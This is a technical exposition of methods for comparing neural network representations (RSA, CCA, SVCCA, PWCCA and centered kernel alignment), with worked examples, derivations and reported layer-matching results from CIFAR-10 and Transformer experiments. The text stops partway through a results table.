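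### Kernels, and a debt to RSA

A kernel is a function that gives a similarity score to any pair of inputs, and a kernel method learns from the table of these scores. In 2002 Nello Cristianini and colleagues proposed kernel alignment, which measures how well such a table agrees with the labels a system should learn. Corinna Cortes, Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh developed a centered version for learning kernels in 2012. Kornblith and colleagues adopted centered kernel alignment to compare two layers instead of a kernel and its labels.

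In its simplest form, with dot products as the similarity scores, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which the statisticians Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier described in 1976. It also equals a coefficient that Ledyard Tucker proposed in a 1951 technical report for the Educational Testing Service. Tucker wanted to compare factor analyses, which explain many test scores by a few underlying factors. CKA therefore has two links to psychology, through Tucker's formula and through the second-order isomorphism behind RSA.

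Kornblith and colleagues also say that RSA inspired them. They cite ten works in that tradition, which compare brain areas, individuals, species, behaviours, and brains with networks. They describe their key insight as measuring the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network and then comparing the two sets of similarities. They credit neuroscience with the name for such a table, the representational similarity matrix, although the tables in RSA usually hold dissimilarities. But they also build on earlier studies of neural networks, listing Laakso and Cottrell first, so the idea also reached them by a route outside neuroscience.

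| Work | Cites Laakso and Cottrell | Cites RSA | Cites other brain research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | no | no | no |
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | no | no | one study |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | no | no | no |
| Kornblith and colleagues, 2019 | yes | yes | yes |

Reference lists are imperfect evidence of influence, since people can absorb an idea without citing it, or cite work they found only after having the idea. Citations can also be imprecise. Raghu and colleagues cite a study by Sussillo and colleagues as a use of canonical correlation, while Kornblith and colleagues list it among studies that use RSA.

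Some people connected the two fields. Kornblith and colleagues thank Gamaleldin Elsayed for comments on their manuscript and cite his 2016 study of motor cortex, whose other authors include two of Sussillo's co-authors. But we can't tell from an acknowledgement what someone contributed, and the overlaps in authorship between the machine learning papers are easier to trace.

Machine learning does not seem to have adopted neuroscience's methods wholesale. Neuroscientists routinely fit regressions, called encoding models, to predict brain responses from a network's features, but Kornblith and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no one who had used linear regression to measure the similarity of neural network representations. They seem to have overlooked a case in a paper they cite, because the linear map of Li and colleagues is a regression when its penalty is zero.

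### Traffic in the other direction

Neuroscientists have since adopted CKA. They group linear CKA with RSA as measures of the geometry of a population's responses, and distinguish both from measures of how well one system's activity predicts another's.

Neuroscientists also use artificial networks to test their statistical methods. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* used simulations with deep networks, along with resampled brain recordings, to check whether its tests reach valid conclusions. Simulations help because the experimenter knows which model generated the data, which is never true of a brain.

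RSA has spread to artificial intelligence, including research on language models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe it as popular in AI, neuroscience and psychology. They warn that it has led to contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with deep networks, and argue that such findings can arise when researchers draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism from similar geometry.

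## How does canonical correlation compare two layers?

Hotelling's canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares all the weighted sums of one layer's neuron responses with all those of the other layer's. Raghu and colleagues describe this geometrically. They treat each neuron's list of responses as a vector, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

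In the square X, the first neuron has the centered responses (1, 1, −1, −1) to the four inputs, and the second has (1, −1, 1, −1). These are two vectors in four-dimensional space, and their weighted sums fill a plane. In the rectangle Y, the first neuron's vector is three times as long, (3, 3, −3, −3), and the second is unchanged. Lengthening a vector does not move it out of the plane, so X and Y span the same plane. RSA gave these layers a Pearson correlation of 0.59 because it compares distances between inputs, but there is no difference between their planes.

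For centered responses, the correlation between two neurons equals the cosine of the angle between their vectors. CCA finds the pair of directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them, then the next closest pair, and so on.

### Finding the best-matched directions

Pick a list of weights w for the neurons of the first layer and a list v for those of the second. The weighted sums Xw and Yv each give one number per input. CCA chooses the weights that make these two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

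ρ₁ = max over w and v of (wᵀ C_XY v) / ( √(wᵀ C_X w) · √(vᵀ C_Y v) ).

Here C_X = XᵀX and C_Y = YᵀY contain the covariances among each layer's neurons, and C_XY = XᵀY contains the covariances between the two layers. These formulas omit the usual scaling factor, which depends on the number of inputs, because it cancels out. The numerator measures how much the two weighted sums vary together, and the denominator removes the effect of their sizes.

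The maximum, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation. The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between a new pair of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with any earlier sum from its own layer. Without this condition, the search would return the first pair again. The process repeats until the smaller layer has no directions left, so layers of 256 and 384 neurons give 256 correlations, each between 0 and 1.

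We can solve this without any search. Substitute a = C_X^(1/2) w and b = C_Y^(1/2) v, which turns the denominator into the product of the lengths of a and b. The numerator becomes aᵀMb, where

M = C_X^(−1/2) C_XY C_Y^(−1/2).

This step, called whitening, rescales each layer so that all its directions vary equally and none correlates with another. It requires C_X and C_Y to be invertible, so no neuron can be an exact weighted sum of other neurons.

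The singular value decomposition then factors M into UΛVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Λ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, in descending order. For a and b of length 1, aᵀMb is largest when a is the first column of U and b is the first column of V, and its value is then the largest singular value. This is the first canonical correlation, and the other singular values are the remaining ones. Because the columns are perpendicular, the weighted sums they define are uncorrelated, as required.

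Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent method that is easier to picture. It replaces each layer's neurons with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, and collects these vectors in matrices Q_X and Q_Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, so they don't depend on the sizes of the original neurons.

For X and Y, all three covariance matrices are diagonal. C_X has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, C_Y has 36 and 4, and C_XY has 12 and 4. Whitening divides the 12 by √4 × √36 and the 4 by √4 × √4, so both canonical correlations and their average are 1.

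The search finds the same maximum correlation if X is replaced by XA, for any invertible matrix A. Because Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w), every weighted sum of the neurons in X is also a weighted sum of the neurons in XA, with different weights, so the search has the same candidates. This also holds for the other layer, which can be multiplied by a different invertible matrix.

A third layer, Z, matches X less well. Its first neuron responds like the first neuron of X, but its second responds to inputs 1 and 4, so its centered responses are (1, −1, −1, 1). This vector is uncorrelated with both neurons of X. The canonical correlations between X and Z are therefore 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Comparing Y with Z gives the same result. With only four inputs, the correlation of 1 was guaranteed. Centered responses to four inputs vary in only three dimensions, and two planes through the origin in three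 dimensions always share a line, so any two layers with two independent neurons each would have had an average of at least 0.5.

Whitening can also make CCA sensitive to small amounts of noise, because it gives a direction that barely varies the same weight as the layer's strongest direction. Kornblith and colleagues note that CCA is sensitive to perturbation when a layer's largest and smallest singular values are very different.

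### Dropping weak directions first

SVCCA addresses this weakness by removing the low-variance directions before the comparison. The procedure has three steps:

1. Apply the singular value decomposition to each centered activation matrix, and keep only as many leading directions as it takes to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced layers.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

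Raghu and colleagues justify the first step by arguing that low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. They illustrate this with three hypothetical layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 line up perfectly with A and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 line up with A, but the other 150 are useful directions that A lacks. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A contains everything useful in B but only a quarter of what is useful in C. Singular value decomposition distinguishes the two cases because about 50 directions capture 99% of the variance in B, while many more are needed for C.

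This example is a better argument for the decomposition than for the final score, because the average correlation is 1 with or without truncation. CCA returns only as many correlations as the smaller layer has dimensions, so A has 50 correlations of 1 with each of the other layers. Truncation changes the average when both layers contain noise. Suppose another layer shares B's 50 useful directions and has 150 noise directions of its own. With plenty of inputs, plain CCA gives about 50 correlations of 1 and 150 near 0, an average of about 0.25. SVCCA gives about 1 if the noise makes up less than 1% of each layer's variance. If the noise is stronger, truncation keeps some of it and may remove a useful direction that varies little.

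Because SVCCA truncates before it computes canonical correlations, it also loses some of their invariance. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear transformation only if truncation keeps the same subspace. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) makes a similar objection.

In the comparison of X with Z, each of X's two neurons accounts for half the variance, so SVCCA keeps both and gives 0.5. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but that neuron now accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. SVCCA therefore drops the second neuron, and the score against Z rises to 1. If we multiply the second neuron's activation by 10 instead, SVCCA keeps only a direction that Z lacks, and the score falls to 0.

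Raghu and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect in trained networks. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel, which doesn't affect CCA, so a batch normalization layer should match the layer before it perfectly. The SVCCA similarity was slightly lower, which they attribute to a change in the directions that make up the 99% of variance SVCCA keeps.

The SVCCA paper describes its 99% rule in two ways. The main text refers to variance, which is proportional to the square of a singular value, but the formula in the appendix sums the singular values themselves. In the example with the first neuron multiplied by 10, the singular values have a ratio of 10 to 1, so the first makes up only 91% of their sum. The appendix's formula therefore keeps both directions, and the score against Z stays at 0.5.

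Later papers use the name SVCCA for still more variants. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) reports that the official code, as used there, removes only directions with variance below 10⁻¹⁰ and then averages the correlations up to a threshold of 0.98. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each layer, however much variance they explain. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to large language models, replaces the average with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. These scores can exceed 1, because the Fisher transformation maps a perfect correlation to infinity and the sum grows with the number of directions. We can't compare SVCCA scores from different papers without checking which version each one used.

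### Convolutional layers

Convolutional layers have to be handled differently because each channel produces a grid of responses, one for each position in the image. To compare two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues treat each channel as one neuron and each position in each image as a separate input. Positions in two different layers don't correspond, so to compare different layers they treat every position in every channel as a neuron. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid then has 65,536 neurons, and processing its covariance matrix takes a great deal of computation. To reduce it, they apply the discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its grid as a sum of waves. This is a rotation of the layer, so the canonical correlations stay the same. After the transform, a response covaries only with the responses of other channels at the same frequency, so the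 covariance matrix splits into 1,024 separate blocks of 64 × 64. By their rough formulas, this reduces the computation about 33,000-fold. The result is exact if all the earlier layers are convolution or pooling layers whose grids wrap around at the edges, and if the dataset includes every shifted copy of every image. Ordinary datasets don't include these copies, but in one channel of an ImageNet network that they examined, the covariances between frequencies were close to zero even so.

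### Do the shared directions matter?

A high canonical correlation shows that two layers share a direction, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from two seeds and applied SVCCA to the corresponding layers. They then projected a layer's output onto its top k SVCCA directions, which removes everything outside them, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining.

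In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more than 25, whether they were chosen at random or were the most active.

They also tested whether each of these directions depended on only a few neurons. After projecting onto the top directions, they projected the result onto the neurons that contributed most to them. Even 100 neurons did not preserve the accuracy of the first 20 directions, which suggests that each direction is spread over at least five neurons on average. This is further evidence against comparing networks neuron by neuron.

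Both baselines used individual neurons, so the experiment shows that a few shared directions are much more useful than a few neurons. It doesn't show whether CCA was needed, because the directions of greatest variance in a single network, which the first step of SVCCA already finds, might have worked as well.

The same projection can compress a network, since the next layer needs fewer weights if it receives 25 numbers instead of 512. Raghu and colleagues compressed the last five layers of a CIFAR-10 network to 35% of their original size with hardly any effect on accuracy. Compression worked better with directions that correlated with the network's own outputs than with directions shared with a second network.

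### Weighting the correlations

If a layer of 512 directions relies almost entirely on 25 of them, an average over all 512 includes many unimportant ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, looked for signs of this by comparing each layer partway through training with the same layer at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing when the network's performance had nearly reached its final level, both in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and in recurrent networks trained to predict words.

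Morcos and colleagues then applied CCA to a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They followed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions over the rest of training. The best-matched directions remained stable, while the worst-matched ones quickly became uncorrelated with the layer's later states. The team concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, because they kept changing while performance did not. The projection test on the 512-neuron layer is more direct evidence, because the network kept its accuracy when the other directions were removed.

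Their solution, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds in the first layer, rescaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the response vector of the layer's j-th neuron. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ,

where ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors. A direction that runs close to many large neurons gets a high weight.

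Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic data with a known answer. They built two artificial layers of 200 neurons, with activations for 2,000 inputs. Both layers contained the same k signal dimensions, randomly rotated in the second layer, and the remaining 200 − k dimensions held smaller noise, generated separately for each layer. They varied k from 20 to 199. As k fell, the plain average of the correlations increasingly underestimated how much the layers had in common. SVCCA was more accurate, and PWCCA was the most accurate and hardly changed.

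This test favours PWCCA, because the noise was deliberately made smaller than the signal and PWCCA gives more weight to large directions. Morcos and colleagues defend the design by citing work on network compression, in which removing the smallest weights does little harm. If a network used a small direction for something important, PWCCA would give it little weight.

They also considered using Bartlett's test to estimate how many of the canonical correlations are statistically significant, then averaging only those. They decided against it because the test has to be repeated for each possible number of correlations, which takes a lot of computation.

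The weights bring back the dependence on scale that CCA had removed. They also come from only one of the two layers, so the score can change when the layers trade places. The example layers show both effects:

| First layer | Second layer | Canonical correlations | Weights | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | Z | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Z | Y | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

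X and Y belong to networks that compute the same function, but Y scores higher against Z than X does, because the direction Y shares with Z is three times as large as its other direction. Z scores lower against Y than Y does against Z, because the two directions of Z are equally large. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not a true distance because of this asymmetry. Kornblith and colleagues add the scores from both orders to remove the asymmetry.

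Rotating the first layer can also change the score, because the formula sums absolute values. Suppose a direction has dot products of 3 and 4 with a layer's two neurons, which gives it a weight of 7 before normalization. A rotation can line the direction up with a single neuron, making the dot products 5 and 0 and the weight 5. The other directions' weights need not fall in proportion, so the normalized weights can change. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the score, since it only changes the order of the sum, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to that too.

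Squaring the dot products removes the problem with rotations, because 3² + 4² equals 5² + 0². Kornblith and colleagues show that if we also square the correlations, PWCCA becomes the share of the first layer's variance that a linear regression on the second layer explains. For Y and Z, this share is 36/40, or 0.9, because Z predicts the first neuron of Y perfectly and the second not at all. The squared score is still asymmetric.

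PWCCA is still used, but researchers calculate it in different ways. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses it to compare the representations of speech models with external properties. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) weights each correlation by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of hᵢ, without reference to the neurons. If every hᵢ has length 1, as in the formula above, the two directions of Y then get equal weights, and Y's score against Z falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

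SVCCA and PWCCA can also be unstable. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) leaves both out of several comparisons that estimate scores from small batches of inputs, because the results varied between random batches and the calculation sometimes failed. This happened most often when a batch had about as many inputs as the layer had neurons. When there are more neurons than inputs, the problem is no longer only numerical, because no score that ignores all invertible linear transformations can tell one layer from another.

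## What does centered kernel alignment change?

Kornblith and colleagues object to similarity scores that do not change under any invertible linear transformation, because such scores can't distinguish between very wide layers and discard the scale of directions in activation space. Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), changes when one direction is stretched more than another.

### When a layer has as many neurons as inputs

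Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns. Suppose both have rank n, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others and requires p to be at least n. Let s be any score that ignores invertible linear transformations of its first layer, so that s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) for every invertible A. Then s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z) for any third layer Z. The proof finds an A that turns X into Y:

1. X has n independent rows of length p. Add p − n more rows, independent of these and of each other, to get a square matrix X′ that has an inverse.
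2. Do the same to Y to get Y′.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of two invertible matrices, A is invertible.
4. Then X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
5. Because s ignores A, s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z).

Y could even be a table of random numbers.

The theorem needs a small change for centered layers, which can't have rank n. Each centered column sums to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others. We can delete the last row of X and of Y and apply the proof to the remaining n − 1 rows. The resulting A also maps the last row of X to the last row of Y, since each is minus the sum of the rows above it. So a centered layer reaches the limit with only n − 1 independent neurons.

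With four inputs, that means three neurons. If the square X has a third neuron with centered responses (1, −1, −1, 1), all three of its canonical correlations with any other layer of three neurons will be 1, as long as that layer's centered responses are linearly independent.

Using more inputs would solve the problem, but there may not be enough. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some networks, especially convolutional ones, have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples. It would be odd if comparing two networks required more data than training them.

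They reject mutual information, which measures how much one set of variables reveals about another, because it is invariant to every invertible transformation, even nonlinear ones. In networks built so that each layer can be exactly reversed, mutual information is the same between any two layers, so it can't distinguish neighbouring layers from distant ones.

### Why the size of a direction might matter

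The second objection, that gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variation, holds however many inputs there are. The square X and the rectangle Y show how large the effect is. Suppose the next layer computes one weighted sum of the activations, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a neuron's weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the sum of that neuron's squared activations. (This simple form holds here because the two neurons are uncorrelated.)

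In X, λ is 4 for both neurons, so a step size of 1/4 gives both weights in one step. In Y, λ is 36 for the first neuron and 4 for the second. A step size of 1/36 gives the first weight in one step, but each step leaves 8/9 of the error in the second, so 31% remains after ten steps. Larger steps help a little, but above 2/36 the first weight overshoots by more each time. If training stops early, the network trained on Y will use the second neuron less.

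Kornblith and colleagues add that similar results hold for networks of infinite width, and that batch normalization would hardly be so popular if scale did not affect training. Rotating the activations, by contrast, does not change the range of training outcomes if the distribution of starting weights is the same in every direction.

This argument is about how networks learn, and doesn't establish that scale matters after training, when the next layer's weights may already compensate for it. A further reason to take scale into account is that the directions of greatest variance, called principal components, are similar across networks trained from different random seeds. Kornblith and colleagues showed this by colouring each CIFAR-10 test image by its position along the first two principal components of a layer in one network, and plotting it along those of the same layer in another.

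Distances between inputs depend mostly on the large components, so these distances are also similar across seeds. They are useful in practice, for example in style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another by comparing images through their activations in a trained network. A score that ignores all invertible linear transformations discards these distances, so it gives the same value to two networks that match only in their largest components and to two that match only in their smallest.

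### From dot products to CKA

CKA starts from the similarity matrix XXᵀ, which holds the dot product of the responses to each pair of inputs. The first row of XXᵀ is (2, 0, 0, −2), and the first row of YYᵀ is (10, 8, −8, −10). In each matrix, the other rows contain the same numbers in other orders.

We compare the two matrices by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Each of the four rows contributes 2·10 + 0·8 + 0·(−8) + (−2)·(−10) = 40, so the total is 160.

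The same number comes from comparing neurons. Let xₖ be the column of responses of neuron k in X, and yₗ the column of neuron l in Y. The entry of XXᵀ for inputs i and j is the sum over k of xᵢₖxⱼₖ, and the entry of YYᵀ is the sum over l of yᵢₗyⱼₗ. Multiplying them and adding over all i and j gives a sum of terms xᵢₖxⱼₖyᵢₗyⱼₗ. For fixed k and l, the sum over i gives the dot product of xₖ and yₗ, and the sum over j gives it again. Therefore

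Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ (xₖ · yₗ)² = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, the first neurons of X and Y have a dot product of 12, the second neurons have a dot product of 4, and the other two pairs have 0. The sum of the squares is 144 + 16 = 160.

The identity also reduces computation. For 10,000 images and two layers of 512 neurons, it replaces two 10,000 × 10,000 tables with a single 512 × 512 table of dot products between neurons.

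Dividing the sum by (n − 1)² turns the squared dot products of centered neurons into squared covariances. The result is the simplest case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. The general form accepts any kernel. If K and L are the two tables of kernel values,

HSIC(K,L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

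where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and H is the matrix that subtracts averages, with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column of a table add up to zero. With certain kernels, called universal, HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. With plain dot products, a value of zero rules out only a linear relation.

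For X and Y, HSIC is 160/9, or 17.8. This number is hard to interpret because doubling every activation in Y would quadruple it. CKA removes the dependence on overall scale by dividing by each layer's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K,L) = HSIC(K,L) / √( HSIC(K,K) · HSIC(L,L) ).

With dot products as the kernel and centered columns, this becomes linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ).

Here ‖XᵀX‖ = √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √(36² + 4²) = 36.22. Their product is 204.9, so CKA is 160/204.9 = 0.78, whereas CCA gives 1. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only when one matrix is a multiple of the other.

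Linear CKA equals Tucker's congruence coefficient and the RV coefficient, which Escoufier introduced in 1970 and 1973, so statisticians had already worked out many of its properties. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) lists several. The coefficient is 0 exactly when every variable in one group is uncorrelated with every variable in the other. When each group has a single variable, it equals the squared correlation, so a CKA of 0.5 between two one-neuron layers corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. Food scientists had used it to compare tasters' descriptions of products with chemical measurements. Josse and Holmes found that researchers working on kernel coefficients seemed to have overlooked the RV coefficient. CKA caught on quickly, and *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes it as one of the most commonly used.

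For a nonlinear version, Kornblith and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(a,b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical responses and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. They make σ a fixed fraction of the median distance between inputs in each layer, so that enlarging a whole layer doesn't change the score.

For X and Y, RBF CKA is 0.77 with a fraction of 0.4 or 0.8, close to the linear score. With a fraction of 0.2 it rises to 0.97, because at that bandwidth most inputs count as almost completely dissimilar in both layers, so both tables are close to the identity matrix. If we reduced σ further, any two layers that gave a different response to every input would approach a score of 1. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear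 kernel by default.

### Canonical correlation, weighted by variance

Linear CKA and CCA both measure the overlap between directions in the two layers. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the principal components of X, each written as a list of n numbers with length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the corresponding sums of squares, which are proportional to the variances. Let v and μ stand for the same quantities in Y. If p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer, the average squared canonical correlation is

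Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p₁,

while linear CKA is

Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

CCA counts every overlap equally, whereas CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two directions. X and Y have the same two directions, so the CCA formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For CKA, the λs are 4 and 4 and the μs are 36 and 4, so the numerator is 4·36 + 4·4 = 160, as before.

If we whiten both layers first, all the variances become equal and CKA becomes the average squared canonical correlation (multiplied by a constant if the layers differ in width). Kornblith and colleagues show that ridge regularization, a standard way of stabilising CCA, gives a family of scores between CCA and CKA, with each λ in the CKA formula replaced by λ/(λ + κ). When κ is 0, the weights are all 1 and the score matches CCA. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the variances and the score approaches CKA.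 For X and Y, κ = 4 gives 0.96. They decided against this family for exploratory work because choosing κ takes extra computation and makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

The layer Z, which shares one direction with X and Y, shows what the weighting costs:

| Layers compared | Average canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.78 |
| X and Z | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Y and Z | 0.5 | 0.70 |
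| X with its second neuron multiplied by 10, and Z | 0.5 | 0.01 |

X, Y and the stretched version of X could all come from networks that compute the same function, yet their CKA scores against Z range from 0.01 to 0.70. If a few directions in a layer have much more variance than the rest, the layer's CKA scores depend almost entirely on those directions. Unlike SVCCA, CKA has no variance threshold, so its score changes smoothly as a neuron's activations are scaled up, instead of jumping when a direction falls below the cutoff. It also gives the same score whichever layer comes first, unlike PWCCA.

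CKA still doesn't give a proper measure of distance. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that 1 − CKA violates the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from A to C can't be longer than going through B. Suppose layer X has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a second layer contains only the first neuron, and a third contains only the second. The smaller layers each have a CKA of 0.71 with X but a CKA of 0 with each other, so the route between them through X has a length of 0.59 and the direct route has a length of 1. As a result, when many networks are clustered by this distance, two networks in the same cluster may have nothing in common. The angle whose cosine is CKA obeys the rule, and in this example the three angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees.

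### RSA with a centering step

RSA compares tables of dissimilarities, while CKA compares tables of similarities. Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that RSA with squared Euclidean distances nevertheless equals linear CKA if one centers the rows and columns of both dissimilarity matrices and compares the matrices by cosine similarity.

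The squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ,

where K is the table of dot products. The term Kᵢᵢ is the same all along row i, and Kⱼⱼ is the same all down column j. Double centering subtracts each row's average and each column's average and adds back the overall average, so both terms disappear. What remains is −2 times the centered table of dot products. The factor of −2 appears for both layers, and so it cancels in the cosine.

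The first rows of the tables for X and Y confirm this:

| Table | First row for X | First row for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 0, 4, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 36, 40 |
| Squared distances, doubly centered | −4, 0, 0, 4 | −20, −16, 16, 20 |
| Dot products | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 10, 8, −8, −10 |

Every entry in the second line is −2 times the entry below it. Over all four rows, the products of the doubly centered distances add up to 640, and the lengths of the two tables are 11.31 and 72.44. The cosine is 640/819.6 = 0.78, the same value as CKA.

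The algebra was already known from Josse and Holmes, who wrote the RV coefficient in terms of doubly centered squared distances, using formulas from 1935 and 1966. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, acknowledges that mathematicians had published essentially identical results, and attributes the oversight to the two communities seldom citing each other.

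Centering can change the score a lot. Without it, the cosine between the two distance tables is 0.91. Williams gives a case with three inputs in which CKA is 0 but the uncentered cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value that three points in a plane can produce. For example, two layers with one neuron each have this property if the neurons' responses are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). The neurons are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, which gives a cosine of exactly 1/3 and a Pearson correlation of −1.

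The equivalence doesn't make published RSA and CKA scores interchangeable. The usual RSA procedure correlates only the entries above the diagonal, which gave 0.59 for X and Y with Pearson correlation and 0.87 with Spearman. Including the zeros on the diagonal raised the Pearson score to 0.78, the same as CKA. The two match because every input in both layers has the same average squared distance to the others, so subtracting the overall average has the same effect as double centering. CKA includes the diagonal entries that neuroscientists leave out, and these inflate the score when there are few inputs.

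The equivalence extends to some other versions of RSA. If we use the correlation r between two response patterns as the kernel, Dᵢⱼ becomes 2 − 2r, which is twice the correlation distance. RSA with correlation distance, centering and cosine similarity is therefore CKA with that kernel. Williams shows that RBF CKA corresponds to RSA after a transformation that preserves small distances and flattens large ones. This resembles a recent variant called topological RSA. The result doesn't cover RSA with Spearman correlation, which is hard to analyse mathematically.

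In practice, statistical results for one method carry over to the other. Error bounds for CKA apply to the matching form of RSA, and the tests that neuroscientists developed for RSA can be adapted to CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) analyses a relative of CKA that leaves out the normalisation, then uses this link to extend the results to RSA. Williams leaves open whether neuroscientists should center their matrices.

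### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network with the highest similarity score, and counted a success if it was in the same position. They left out the final, output layer. The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most alike, which is plausible for such networks.

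| Score | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 | 99.3% |

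Random guessing among nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time, so most of the CCA-based scores were no better than chance, and the plain average was far below it. Width is one likely reason, because even two unrelated layers overlap by accident. Their expected average squared canonical correlation is p/(n − 1), where p is the number of neurons in the wider layer and n is the number of examples, so a very wide layer can outscore the correct match. The widest layers in these networks are near the input, where 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid make 16,384 neurons, compared with 50,000 training images. The theorem describes the extreme case of this effect. Kornblith and colleagues tried other truncation thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the layer structure.

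Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the normalisation, and it found the right layer 22.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations gets a high score against almost any other layer. The weaker result for the narrowest RBF kernel fits the example of X and Y, where a small bandwidth made different layers look nearly identical.

The gap between CKA and the other scores largely disappeared on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers from different seeds to translate English into German, and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part that reads the English sentence. These sublayers alternate between self-attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward networks, which process each word separately. The inputs were 75,804 tokens (words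 or pieces of words) from 3,000 sentences. Each sublayer carries out four operations in sequence, and the researchers recorded activations after each one:

| Score | After layer normalization | After scaling each channel | After attention or feed-forward | After adding the sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
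| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
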